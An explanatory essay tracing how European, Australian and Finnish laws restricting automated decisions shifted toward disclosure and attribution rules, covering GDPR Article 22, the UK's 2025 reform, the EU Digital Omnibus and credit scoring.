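# How bans on decisions by machines turn into rules about who answers for them

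## What a ban, a disclosure rule and an attribution rule are

Automated decision-making is the use of technology to make a decision or carry out part of the process that leads to one. Banks use it to refuse loans, and governments use it to calculate benefits and grant visas. Related technology lands aircraft and steers cars. The Australian Attorney-General's Department, in *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), reported that most federal systems apply fixed rules, such as a formula in a statute for calculating a payment rate. Other systems use AI to infer a result from data.

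Several laws first forbade machines to decide something and later permitted it, provided that someone disclosed the machine's role or answered for the result. Other fields never had a ban, and some bans have held. This history matters to the debate about red lines, which are proposals to prohibit certain AI behaviors or uses outright. Many of these proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Supporters of red lines need to know how earlier bans gave way. They also need to know whether those bans all existed, because the record is less discouraging than it looks if some did not.

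### Six forms of rule and one refused loan

Suppose a baker applies to a bank for $20,000 to buy an oven. The bank's program attaches a stranger's unpaid debt to the baker's file, the baker's score falls below the cut-off, and the program refuses the loan. Six kinds of rule could govern that refusal. They are listed below from strictest to loosest, by how much they let the program do.

A bright-line prohibition forbids a defined act outright, so anyone can recognise a breach without weighing circumstances. Here, it might say that no lender may use a computer program to assess an applicant. Using a program to refuse an applicant would break that rule whether the refusal was accurate or, as in the baker's case, mistaken.

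A prohibition with exceptions bans machine decisions by default and lists the cases where they are allowed, such as loans under $5,000 or applicants who agree in writing. Its effect depends heavily on whether the rule requires the bank to show that an exception applies or the regulator to show that none does.

A rule requiring a human to decide lets a program contribute but leaves the final decision to a person. The program may score the baker, but only a loan officer may refuse the loan. The obvious weakness is that the officer may click "confirm" four hundred times a day without considering the results. Such a rule therefore depends on meaningful human involvement, which is review by a person who has the authority, information and time to change the machine's result and who really considers doing so. A decision made without it is a solely automated decision, the category that Article 22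 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts. The loan officer is a responsible human, a person whom a rule requires to approve, supervise or answer for what a machine does.

Under a conditional permission, the program may refuse the baker as long as the bank maintains listed safeguards, such as a yearly test for wrongly matched debts and a right to have an employee re-examine the file.

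A disclosure rule lets the program decide if the bank tells the applicant, a regulator or the public that it uses the program, the reasons for the program's decisions, or when the program fails. The baker would get a letter saying that a program refused the loan because of an unpaid debt. The baker still wouldn't have the loan for the oven, but would know which record to dispute.

An attribution rule lets a machine act, but the law treats a particular person or organisation as having acted and holds them responsible. If a bank's program refuses a baker a loan, the bank has refused it. The bank can't avoid responsibility by blaming the program, but the rule gives it no new duties. If the bank would owe the baker nothing for a loan officer's mistake, it owes nothing when the program makes the same mistake.

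The table shows what each form would mean for the baker if no other law helped. In practice, contract, discrimination or data protection law often would help.

| Form of rule | Who may refuse the loan | Whom the bank must tell | Who pays for the mistake | What a regulator has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright-line prohibition | A person working without the program | No one | The bank, which owes a penalty for using the program at all | That the bank ran the program on the application |
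| Prohibition with exceptions | The program inside an exception, a person outside it | Anyone the exception names, such as an applicant who must agree | The bank outside an exception, the baker inside one | That the program ran and, if the burden falls on the regulator, that no exception applied |
| Requirement that a human decide | A person, with the program's advice | No one, unless the rule adds a notice | The bank if the officer's review was empty, otherwise the baker | That the officer lacked authority, information or time, or never really considered the file |
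| Conditional permission | The program, while the safeguards stand | The applicant, if notice is one of the safeguards | The bank if a safeguard was missing, otherwise the baker | That a safeguard was missing or too weak |
| Disclosure rule | The program | The applicant, the regulator or the public | The baker; the bank pays only for silence or a false account | That the notice was absent, late or untrue |
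| Attribution rule | The program | No one | The bank, wherever it would pay for an officer's mistake | That the program was the bank's, and that the same refusal by an officer would have been unlawful |

Ranking the rules from strict to loose doesn't reliably show how much a mistake will cost the bank. If the law already makes lenders pay for every wrongful refusal, a bank may worry more about an added attribution rule than about a conditional permission whose safeguards its compliance staff can check off.

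A legislature can also combine disclosure and attribution rules with any of the other forms. It can ban the program and require lenders to report breaches, or require a human decision and name the officer who answers for it. A new disclosure duty is therefore weak evidence that a ban has ended, because both may be in force.

### Rules and standards

The regulator can enforce the bright-line prohibition with little more than the bank's computer logs, but to enforce the requirement that a human decide, it needs to know how long officers spent on each file, how often they overruled the program and what would have happened to them if they had overruled it more often. Lawyers call this the difference between rules, in a narrow sense, and standards. Legal Theory Lexicon's *Rules, Standards, and Principles* (2004), an introduction for law students, contrasts "bright lines" with "fuzzy lines" and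 gives the "reasonable person" test of negligence law as an example of the less definite kind.

Kaplow's economic analysis, *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), distinguishes the two by when their content is set. Lawmakers set a rule's content before anyone acts, while a court or agency sets a standard's content afterwards, when it judges what someone did. Rules usually cost more to write, and standards usually cost more to apply, both for people working out what the law allows and for adjudicators. Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can find out cheaply how it applies to them. For mass decisions such as consumer loans, this favours rules, because the legislature pays to draft a rule once, while the extra cost of applying a standard recurs with every file.

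Kaplow also distinguished when a law's content is decided from how detailed the law is. A ban with thirty exceptions is still a rule, although a complicated one. It becomes a standard only when someone has to decide later what it means, as would happen if a single exception for "appropriate" uses replaced the thirty.

A rule catches some harmless cases and misses some harmful ones. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, called a rule an "entrenched" generalisation, meaning one that officials follow even where following it defeats its purpose. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to ensure that drivers are responsible, but it keeps some careful fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless adults on. Similarly, a ban on computer assessment of loans would outlaw a program that correctly turned away applicants too young to borrow, but would allow a loan officer to apply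 a paper scorecard as mechanically as any computer.

Schauer's other example is a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign. An official who admits a well-behaved guide dog seems to claim less authority than one who extends the rule to keep out bears and pigs. Schauer warned that this impression depends on a view about which official errors are worse. If the impression is right, it would help explain why a prohibition might narrow more easily than it widens, because harmless cases keep producing sympathetic requests for exceptions.

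The choice also determines who holds power. A police officer who may ticket only drivers above 55 miles per hour decides just how fast a car was going, whereas an officer told to "ensure safe driving" decides what safe driving is. Schauer's book *Playing by the Rules* (1991) develops this defence of rules as a way of allocating power among decision-makers. When the rule for the bank changes from "no programs" to "meaningful human involvement", the legislature loses power. Some of it goes to regulators and courts, but the bank gets to use it first, because its managers decide how many files a bank officer must clear in an hour.

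Schauer described the two approaches as points on a continuum, and a regulator can move a requirement along it. For example, it could replace "meaningful" with "at least ten minutes per file". Compliance would then be easy to check, but an officer could comply by leaving the file open for ten minutes without reading it.

### A computer's decision that counts as a minister's

Australian migration law contains a nearly pure attribution rule, section 495A of the *Migration Act 1958*. Parliament inserted it in 2001, according to LSJ's *Computer says no*, an article for Australian lawyers. The wording here is from the version in force on 4 June 2026 on the Federal Register of Legislation, the official database of Australian statutes. The Register has since added a compilation dated 8 October 2026.

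Section 495A(1) lets the Minister arrange for computer programs to make decisions, exercise powers or meet obligations under listed parts of migration law, chiefly those on applying for and granting visas. The Minister can add provisions to the list by legislative instrument, without a new Act. Under the attribution rule in section 495A(2), the Minister "is taken to have" made any decision that the program made under such an arrangement. Lawyers call this a deeming provision, because the law treats something as having happened whether or not it did. The section does not require anyone to look at the file or to tell applicants that a program made the decision. Its one condition is that the program run "under the Minister's control", which it does not define.

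An officer may sign a certificate stating whether the program was functioning correctly at a given time. Under section 271, that certificate is prima facie evidence, which a court or tribunal accepts unless the other side disproves it. Legally, the program is functioning correctly when its results comply with the Act and would be valid if the Minister had reached them without it. An applicant who blames the software may therefore have to disprove a certificate from the department that runs it.

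Section 495B lets the Minister replace a program's decision with one that favours the applicant, but only if a certificate states that the program was malfunctioning. The Minister has no duty to consider doing so. Applicants keep any review rights the rest of the law gives them, and the Attorney-General's Department has stated that administrative law applies equally to human and automated decisions.

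The same Act also requires a human to make some decisions. When the Minister delegates the power to grant visas, section 497 frees the delegate from clerical tasks, but the delegate must still decide each case. Under section 501, only the Minister personally may refuse or cancel a visa in the national interest without first hearing the person affected. Because one statute can contain several forms of rule, it is risky to describe a whole field of law as having a ban or lacking one.

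Provisions like section 495A have multiplied. The Attorney-General's Department counted 46 instances of primary legislation that authorise automated decisions, some with safeguards and some without. Criticism has centred on decisions that call for judgment. iTnews reported in *Gov asked to explain automated decision plans in migration, biosecurity* that a parliamentary committee asked the then Home Affairs minister, Clare O'Neil, for an assurance that a tool would not completely automate discretionary decisions. The committee feared that software would apply fixed criteria where officials ought to weigh each case on its merits.

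In 2026 the government went further in a bill for the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people. In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission from the University of Technology Sydney, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) objected that the bill as introduced expressly allowed computer programs to exercise discretion and form evaluative judgments, which to their knowledge no Australian law had done before. They wanted any such provision to identify the legally responsible officers and the safeguards that apply.

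A government amendment added a disclosure rule that requires the head of the agency running the NDIS to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The bill is now in force as Act No. 66 of 2026, as listed on the Federal Register of Legislation.

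The demand for more than attribution grew out of Robodebt, an automated debt-recovery scheme that a royal commission found unlawful. According to Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), the scheme wrongly assessed at least 450,000 people as owing money to the government. Chaney, an independent member of parliament, has introduced a bill that would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review across federal services, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026). In September 2026 the government was still consulting on its own framework.

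### Three tests for erosion

Erosion here means replacing a prohibition with a weaker kind of rule on the same conduct. It can happen by amendment, exception, interpretation or practice. Three tests distinguish it from other kinds of legal change.

Evidence of a ban has to be a written, dated rule that forbade the machine's act. It is not enough that the law was silent or that no machine could yet do the job.

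A ban's scope has shrunk if it now forbids less conduct than it did at the start. An amendment that exempts small loans shrinks a ban openly. A regulator can achieve much the same by interpreting "assess" to exclude calculating a score. A change in practice is the hardest to detect, because officers stop reading the files while the text stays the same.

A ban on decisions by machines has turned into a disclosure rule or an attribution rule only if someone must now disclose, or answer for, conduct that the ban prohibited. Sometimes a legislature repeals a ban without replacing it, which is deregulation. It may also replace the ban with a conditional permission, which erodes the ban too, though the safeguards may protect people better than a notice would.

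Section 495A meets only part of this test. It is plainly an attribution rule, but no express ban on computers appears to have preceded it. The Act gave powers to a Minister, who could delegate them to people, and the obstacle to automation was doubt over whether a program could validly exercise them. A critic could reply that section 497 in effect requires a human to decide, because a delegate must take the decision in each case, and that section 495A provided a way around that requirement. Such disputes are likely wherever a law refers to people because only people could do the work when legislators wrote it.

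## The European rule on automated decisions, from France in 1978 to the UK in 2026

European data protection law passes the first test for erosion because France wrote a ban on certain machine decisions into a dated statute. Article 2 of its data protection law of 6 January 1978 barred courts from basing a judgment on an automated profile of a person, and barred public bodies and companies from relying on such a profile alone. The EU adopted the rule in a 1995 directive and again in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016. The United Kingdom kept a copy when it left the EU and replaced it with a looser rule in 2025. Much of the change in the rule over those years concerned a few words.

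### A ban on a danger that had not arrived

In the early 1970s the French government planned a system called SAFARI, which would have linked the state's files on every citizen through a single identifying number. Le Monde disclosed the plan in March 1974, and the outcry led to a general law on computing and civil liberties. The law included a rule on automated decisions, although the earlier data protection laws of Hesse and West Germany had none, as Djeffal recounts in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (2020).

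The government's 1976 bill would have barred courts and public administration from making automated processing the only basis ("seul fondement") of a decision that involved judging someone's behaviour. Parliament extended the ban to private decisions, including those by employers, insurers and banks. For courts it also struck out the word "seul", so that a judge could not use a profile even as one consideration among several. But it limited the ban to processing that produced a definition of someone's "profile or personality".

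Because of that phrase, the 1978 law never forbade machine decisions in general. Article 2 did not cover a program that calculated a pension from years of service, for example, because the program did not profile anyone. Where the article did apply, it prohibited courts outright from basing a decision on a profile. Administrations and companies could consult a profile as long as it was not the whole basis of the decision, so a human had to decide.

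Jacques Thyraud gave the reasons in his 1977 report to the Senate on the bill. French legislators had looked at "crime coefficients" in the United States and feared that decisions would lose their "humane character". They conceded that human decisions could be "fallible" too. They also worried about a general "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", especially where a decision required someone to interpret the law. Djeffal observes that they were thinking of a distant scenario, not of a particular system that needed regulation.

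So the French ban was meant both to stop people from avoiding responsibility and to keep decisions humane. A later statute could achieve the first aim without the second by letting a computer decide and naming an official to answer for the result.

### Brussels turns the ban into a right

In 1990 the European Commission proposed a directive to bring national data protection laws into line. Its rule on automated decisions followed the French one closely, but it did not mention courts and was worded as an individual right. The French article opened with "No decision", while the Commission's draft gave each person a right "[n]ot to be subject to an administrative or private decision" that had automated profiling as its "sole basis". The draft rule contained no exceptions. Djeffal treats it as a general prohibition, though lawyers would later argue about whether a person had to invoke the right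 for it to apply.

The Commission explained that powerful institutions with large files on individuals could base decisions on a person's "data shadow", leaving the person with no influence over them. The European Parliament accepted the aim, but its 1992 amendment allowed automated decisions where the person had asked for the assessment or consented to it, and in some other listed circumstances. The amendment also gave people a right to learn of and challenge the information and arguments that a program had used against them.

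The Commission's revised draft, later the same year, rejected consent as a ground. It allowed automated decisions only when someone was entering into or carrying out a contract, or when a law authorised the decision. The old French worry reappeared in its commentary, which warned that a computer's result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character" and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and so abdicate responsibility. The loan officer who clicks "confirm" all day fits this description, and a ban on relying *solely* on a machine does little to prevent the problem.

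Article 15 of Directive 95/46/EC, which the EU adopted in 1995, gave every person the right not to be subject to a decision with legal or significant effects if it rested solely on automated processing that evaluated "certain personal aspects" of them, such as creditworthiness or performance at work. The directive kept the exceptions for contracts and statutes but weakened the safeguards. Under the Commission's 1992 draft, the protective measures for contract decisions "must include" arrangements for people to defend their point of view. The directive listed such arrangements only as an example, introduced by "such as". It also required no safeguards when an automated decision gave people the contract they had asked for, so an insurer needed them only for refusals and other unwelcome answers.

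A directive binds member states to a result but leaves the drafting to them, and their laws varied a good deal. Germany wrote a prohibition into its Federal Data Protection Act. Britain's Data Protection Act 1998 gave people a right they had to exercise by written notice. Without that notice, an organisation could lawfully decide by computer, but it had to tell the person it had done so, and the person then had 21 days to demand a reconsideration.

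When France amended its law in 2004, it kept the words "No decision" but added that certain contract decisions did not count as resting solely on automated processing, so long as the person had been able to comment. A computer could thus refuse someone a contract without the law treating the refusal as a decision by computer alone. Parliament had narrowed the ban by redefining what it covered, a change that is easy to miss for anyone who reads only the first line of the article.

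### What the GDPR tightened and what it loosened

The Commission reopened the text in 2012 by proposing a regulation, a type of law that applies directly in every member state. The proposal allowed consent as an exception, which the Commission had ruled out twenty years earlier. The European Parliament responded in 2014 with a version stricter than anything France had imposed on companies. Profiling with legal or similarly significant effects could not be based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, and it had to include a human assessment with an explanation. "Predominantly" would have covered many ordinary decisions, including those made by officers who nearly always follow the score. Negotiators dropped the word during talks with the Council of the EU, where national governments legislate.

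Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, has four parts:

1. A data subject, meaning the person whose data an organisation uses, has a right not to face decisions that rest "solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects.
2. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent.
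3. For contract and consent decisions, the organisation must provide at least a right to human intervention, a chance for people to express their point of view and a way to contest the decision.
4. Decisions under any of the exceptions may not rest on sensitive data, such as health or religion, without explicit consent or a substantial public interest, together with safeguards.

Other articles add disclosure. An organisation that takes such decisions must tell people so and give them meaningful information about the logic involved.

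The rule did not weaken steadily after 1978, because the GDPR is stricter than the 1995 directive in several ways. It did loosen the rule by allowing automated decisions based on consent, which an organisation with enough bargaining power can often obtain. But the directive had let organisations automate any decision taken in the course of entering into or performing a contract, whereas the GDPR's contract exception covers only decisions *necessary* for the contract. The GDPR also made human intervention, which the directive did not mention, a minimum safeguard. It dropped the directive's phrase about evaluating "certain personal aspects", so on its ordinary reading Article 22 covers a solely automated decision whether or not the program profiles anyone. According to Djeffal, some German commentators have tried to read that limit back in. Djeffal treats this as a choice between a narrow rule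 against profiling and a general rule on when machines may decide.

The justification had also changed. In 1977 automated decisions were seen as a future threat. By the 2010s the Commission was arguing for a common market in services that already used them. It worried about hampering useful services, and also that citizens would avoid services for fear of constant monitoring. Djeffal reads the whole history as a move from a general prohibition, aimed at an imagined future, to a regulation that separates lawful uses from unlawful ones.

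### Prohibition, or right to be invoked

The word "right" in Article 22(1) left it unclear whether the article is a prohibition or a right that people must invoke. Suppose a retailer's software rejects three thousand job applicants overnight and none of the three exceptions applies. If Article 22 is a prohibition, the retailer has broken the law with each rejection, and a regulator can act without waiting for a complaint. If it is a right that people must invoke, the retailer has done nothing wrong until an applicant objects, and most applicants will never learn that they had reason to. Djeffal points out that the second reading would tempt organisations to break the rule in the hope that nobody would invoke it.

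The argument that Article 22 is a right people must invoke rests mostly on its wording and its place in the chapter on the rights of the data subject, next to the right to object, which people do have to exercise. The argument that it is a prohibition rests on how the article works. If the rule applied only to people who objected, an exception for those who had given explicit consent would be almost unnecessary. The minimum safeguards would make little sense either, since a person who could stop an automated decision by objecting would hardly need a further right to contest it.

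The EU's data protection regulators, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, read the rule as a prohibition in guidelines finalised in February 2018. The Court of Justice of the EU did the same in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, on credit scores, which settled the dispute within the EU. The British law of 1998 took the other approach. From 2001, when Germany's prohibition took effect, until the GDPR applied in 2018, an organisation in London could automate a decision about anyone who had not objected in writing beforehand, while one in Berlin generally could not.

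A second dispute is over how much a human must do before a decision no longer counts as solely automated. The Working Party required someone with "the authority and competence" to change the result, and dismissed token gestures. The commentators whom Djeffal surveys propose other tests, such as the reviewer's qualifications or actual influence on the outcome. On an opposing view, it is enough that a person formally takes the decision and is accountable for it. This turns the rule into something close to an attribution rule, with the human present chiefly so that someone can be blamed.

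Djeffal proposes treating Article 22 as an obligation about design. The article requires "measures to safeguard" a person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests, and the list of measures is open. On this reading, an organisation should therefore work out what its particular system puts at risk and build in the right protection, instead of ticking off a fixed set of rights. In tax enforcement, for example, German law keeps the workings of the tax authority's risk-management software secret, because taxpayers who knew how it picked out suspicious returns could avoid detection. Independent oversight may protect people better than an explanation would in such cases.

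That argument is sound for tax fraud. The drawback, as usual with a standard, is that the organisation that built the system is the first to decide what "suitable measures" means. Djeffal accepts this in exchange for flexibility, but a person turned down for a job may disagree.

### Statutes that authorise the machine

The exception for decisions authorised by law let governments exempt themselves if they passed laws with safeguards. Germany had already done so. Since 2017, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue a fully automated decision where a law permits it and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgment. France and Finland followed, and both had to answer an objection about responsibility.

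France used the exception in its data protection law of 20 June 2018, which opened individual administrative decisions in general to algorithms. Senators challenged the bill before the Constitutional Council, the court that reviews French statutes. They argued that programs able to rewrite their own rules would leave the administration without control of its own power. In decision 2018-765 DC, of 12 June 2018, the Council upheld the provision, and listed the conditions that made it acceptable:

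- The decision has to state that the administration used an algorithm, and the administration must explain on request how the algorithm mainly works.
- The person must be able to appeal to the administration, which may not rely on the algorithm alone when it answers.
- The algorithm may not process sensitive data.
- If the administration cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it may not use the algorithm as the sole basis of a decision.

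The Council then set a limit that the statute had not stated explicitly. The organisation in charge must master the program and its changes well enough to explain to a person, in detail and in intelligible form, how it applied to their case. The Council concluded that an administration therefore may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the organisation's control and validation. This prohibition is narrow, because an official may still use such a system as an aid.

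The French reform clearly weakened the ban in Article 2 of the 1978 law. Conduct that the law had forbidden to every administration became lawful under listed safeguards, most of which require disclosure. But since July 2020, an individual decision that the administration makes solely by algorithm is void if it does not include the required notice. The reform also kept the ban on automated judgments by courts.

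No Finnish statute had specifically banned computers from making administrative decisions, and agencies such as the tax authority routinely automated large numbers of them. But the constitution makes civil servants responsible for the lawfulness of their official acts and requires every exercise of public power to have a basis in an Act of Parliament. In 2018 and 2019 the Constitutional Law Committee, the parliamentary body that reviews bills for constitutionality, objected that proposals for automated decisions left unclear who would bear that responsibility, and it called for general legislation. In November 2019 a deputy parliamentary ombudsman found that the tax authority's automated assessments lacked a proper legal basis, and raised the same problem of accountability.

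Finland's rules on automated decisions came into force on 1 May 2023, as a new chapter of the Administrative Procedure Act and matching rules on how authorities manage information. An authority may decide a case automatically if it has judged in advance that nothing in the case needs individual consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. The decision must follow processing rules that people wrote beforehand, which excludes systems that learn their own criteria from data. The authority must tell the person concerned that the decision was automated and must normally let them ask for a correction. Before using an automated process, the authority must document it and formally decide to introduce it.

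That last requirement does the most to meet the committee's objection. No official signs the individual decision, so responsibility moves back to the officials who approved the rules and put the system into service. The Finnish law is an attribution rule with conditions. It did not erode a ban, because Finland had no express national ban to replace. Like section 495A of the Australian Migration Act, it gave a doubtful practice a firm legal footing. But the Australian section settles whose decision it is in a single line, without the record the Finnish law requires of how the decision was made.

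### The British replacement

In 2021 a British government taskforce on regulatory reform recommended abolishing Article 22. It argued that the article made automating routine processes burdensome and costly. It also argued that the article failed in its purpose, because the rule no longer covered a biased or inexplicable result once a person had reviewed it. The government consulted on removing the article, met heavy opposition and decided to rewrite it instead. A first bill to do so lapsed when Parliament was dissolved for the 2024 election. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made the change, and its Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in British law on 5 February 2026.

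Under the new articles, an organisation may take a significant decision by solely automated means on nearly any legal ground for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. It no longer has to fit the decision within an exception. Article 22C requires the organisation to give people information about such decisions and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

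A stricter rule remains for sensitive data. Under Article 22B, an organisation may not take a solely automated decision based even partly on data such as health, ethnicity or religion unless the person has explicitly consented, or the decision has a basis in contract or law and also meets a test of substantial public interest. Article 22B also bars solely automated decisions when the organisation relies on "recognised legitimate interests", a new list of purposes, such as national security and crime prevention, for which it need not weigh its own interest against the individual's.

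Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, a test that European regulators had put only in guidelines. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling. Article 22D lets the Secretary of State specify what does and does not count as meaningful human involvement, through regulations that both Houses of Parliament must approve. Ministers could use this power to raise the standard, for example by ruling out reviewers who cannot change the outcome. They could also declare that a quick check is enough, which would take a whole class of decisions outside the safeguards without a new Act.

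By the three tests, this is the clearest case of erosion in Europe. A rule with a definite date forbade the conduct, that rule now covers only sensitive data and a few other cases, and the law permits the rest on conditions. A defender of the Act could reply that, for about eighteen years before the GDPR applied, British law had treated the rule as a right that people had to invoke, and that the EU court's contrary ruling came after Brexit and did not bind British judges. This reply has some force as history. But it also means that people in Britain had a default prohibition for only a few years, and lost it just as the use of such systems was growing.

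The UK's safeguards are hardly weaker than the GDPR's. A rejected job applicant can demand a human reviewer in Leeds, much as in Lyon. But an employer in Lyon must first show that it was entitled to automate the decision, while one in Leeds needs only an ordinary legal ground and a working complaints process. The applicant's protection in Leeds starts when they use that process.

### The Commission's proposal to recast Article 22

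The Commission proposed its own change in November 2025 in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify several EU data laws. The proposal would have dropped the words "shall have the right not to be subject" and replaced them with a rule that a decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing" but "only where" one of the three existing grounds applied. Under an addition to the contract ground, a decision could be necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

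EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, set out the main objections in its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026). It argued that the proposal turned a ban with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions, weakening Article 22 as a structural safeguard. It expected automated decisions to become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and human intervention to become a formality.

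The Commission's proposed "may, only where" is logically the same as "may not, unless". An employer without one of the three grounds would break the law under either wording. The Commission's version would also have removed the last textual support for the view that people have to invoke the rule, because it no longer refers to a right. There is a real, though speculative, risk that the new wording would change how courts interpret the rule, because European courts read exceptions narrowly and a lawyer could argue that conditions on a permission do not call for the same strictness.

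The Commission's clause on necessity would change outcomes directly. In their 2018 guidelines, the regulators held that an automated decision is not necessary if the organisation could reach the same goal by other effective, less intrusive means. They allowed that a company with tens of thousands of applications for one post might need software to sift them. Under the Commission's clause, the availability of a human recruiter would no longer count against using software. A recital (which guides interpretation but is not binding) in the proposal kept a duty to choose the less intrusive option, but only when "several equally effective automated processing solutions exist", so software would be compared only with other software.

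The Commission's reason for the clause was legal certainty, and it has a serious argument. With enough time and staff, people can make almost any decision that a computer can. If that possibility makes automation unnecessary, the contract exception covers very little, and organisations that want to automate lawfully must rely on consent, which job applicants can rarely give freely. Business groups welcomed the clause for this reason. But the clause only establishes that the possibility of a human decision does not make automation unnecessary. It gives no test for what would, so an organisation could come to treat "necessary" as meaning "convenient at our volume".

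The table compares how the texts apply to an employer whose software alone rejects an applicant, where the software uses no sensitive data and no statute authorises the practice.

| Text | Ground the employer needs | Effect of having a recruiter who could have decided |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, in force | Necessity for a contract, or explicit consent | Counts against necessity if the recruiter would be an effective and less intrusive alternative |
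| UK Articles 22A to 22D, in force | Almost any ordinary ground for using personal data | None |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Necessity for a contract, or explicit consent | None, by express words |
| Council draft, June 2026 | Necessity for a contract, or explicit consent, as exceptions to a right | Probably little, if the recital in the May draft stands |

Under all four, the applicant could obtain human intervention, comment and contest the result.

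### What the Council restored

National governments began to cut the package back almost at once, in the Council's first compromise text of 20 February 2026. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), published in March, this text removed several of the most dangerous changes to the GDPR, though the group still wanted legislators to reject the whole package. In a longer analysis, *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026), EDRi welcomed the deletions because they preserved key safeguards, and warned that other changes could still affect how regulators and courts applied those safeguards.

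The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text of 21 May, rewrites Article 22 but keeps its opening words. The data subject "shall have the right not to be subject" to a solely automated decision "unless" one of the three grounds applies. The text also keeps the three minimum safeguards and the limit on sensitive data. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft of 22 June, uses the same formula.

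The Council took the Commission's changes out of the article, but Recital 38 of the May text appears to keep the Commission's statement that an organisation may use solely automated processing even though a human could also take the decision. If that sentence reaches the final law, the article will look almost exactly as it did in 2016, but courts will have guidance to read "necessary" more loosely. The Council would then have dropped only the less important of the Commission's two changes and moved the other to a recital.

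Supporters of reform dislike this outcome too, for a different reason. Barczentewicz complained in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) that the Council's approach "trims the statute, fattens the recitals" and leaves more of the interpretation to the regulators whose expansive readings had made reform necessary. Barczentewicz was writing about the package as a whole, but recital 38 fits the description. If an employer relied on it, regulators could weigh it against the unchanged words of the article. The Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv also complained, in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, that the Council was retreating from simplification.

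The Omnibus, which is meant to reduce paperwork, would relax the obligation to inform people about the use of their data in simple, direct relationships, such as that between a craftsman and a client. Under the June mandate, the existing obligation would still apply to any organisation that takes automated decisions under Article 22.

Member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, under the Irish presidency. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the position keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data, makes it easier to use such data to train AI, reduces cookie banners and leaves incident reporting to national portals. White does not mention Article 22, so the June mandate remains the best guide to what governments want on that article. Rudl reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that Germany, Austria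 and Estonia voted against the position. The German objections Rudl describes concerned cookies and the lack of a prior impact assessment.

The European Parliament has yet to agree on its own position. Its political groups were still far apart in early October, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. Rudl expects a common position in February, after which negotiations between the institutions can begin. National leaders called in March 2026 for agreement on all the pending simplification packages by the end of the year, but on Rudl's timetable this one will miss that date. Until the three institutions agree, the 2016 text of Article 22 still binds organisations in the EU.

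## Credit scoring in the United States and Europe

American lenders were refusing loans by formula years before France passed its 1978 law on automated profiling. Congress allowed this but regulated which facts could go into the formula and what lenders had to tell the people they turned down. European law restricted solely automated decisions about credit, but German courts long held that a credit score only prepared a decision. This kept most scoring outside the restriction until the EU's highest court ruled otherwise in 2023.

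### How a scorecard reaches a decision

A scorecard is a table of points for facts about an applicant, such as years at the same address. To build one, a lender compares past borrowers who repaid with those who defaulted, finds the facts that differ most between the two groups, and gives more points to answers that were more common among those who repaid. The applicant's points add up to a score, and the lender refuses anyone whose score is below a cut-off.

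Lenders usually scale the points so that a fixed increase doubles the odds of repayment. Suppose that among past borrowers with 200 points, ten repaid for every one who defaulted, and that each extra 20 points doubles those odds. The odds for a score S are then 10 × 2^((S − 200)/20), which gives 20 to 1 at 220 points and 5 to 1 at 180. The cut-off depends on the lender's profit from a repaid loan and its loss from a default. If it earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $10,000 on a default, it breaks even at 10 to 1, so it refuses applicants below 200.

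Here is an invented scorecard for the baker whose file contains a stranger's unpaid debt. The bank will need the averages in the last two columns to explain the refusal.

| Fact scored | Baker's answer | Baker's points | Average for applicants just above the cut-off | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time at address | Six years | 45 | 35 | 37 |
| Time in business | Three years | 40 | 42 | 49 |
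| Debts as a share of income | 30% | 35 | 41 | 42 |
| Unpaid debts on credit file | One | 10 | 50 | 55 |
| Bank accounts | Checking only | 30 | 33 | 36 |
| Total | | 160 | 201 | 219 |

A score of 160 implies odds of 2.5 to 1, so the program refuses the loan. A clean credit file would have earned 60 points instead of 10, for a total of 210, and the baker would have received the loan for the oven.

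A loan officer might have made the same mistake. In a report to Congress comparing officers' judgment with credit scoring, the Federal Reserve noted that both ordinarily use the same credit records, and that many officers also consider a statistical score. Both methods assume that past behaviour predicts repayment, though not with certainty. Human and scored decisions were therefore already hard to separate in ordinary lending.

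### The inputs that American lenders may not use

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 regulated credit files but not lenders' methods. It limits who may obtain a credit report, lets people see and dispute what a credit bureau holds on them, and requires a lender that refuses someone because of a report to name the bureau that supplied it. According to the Federal Reserve, later amendments also require the refusal notice to state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. American law thus treats the decision as the lender's, even when the lender closely follows the bureau's score.

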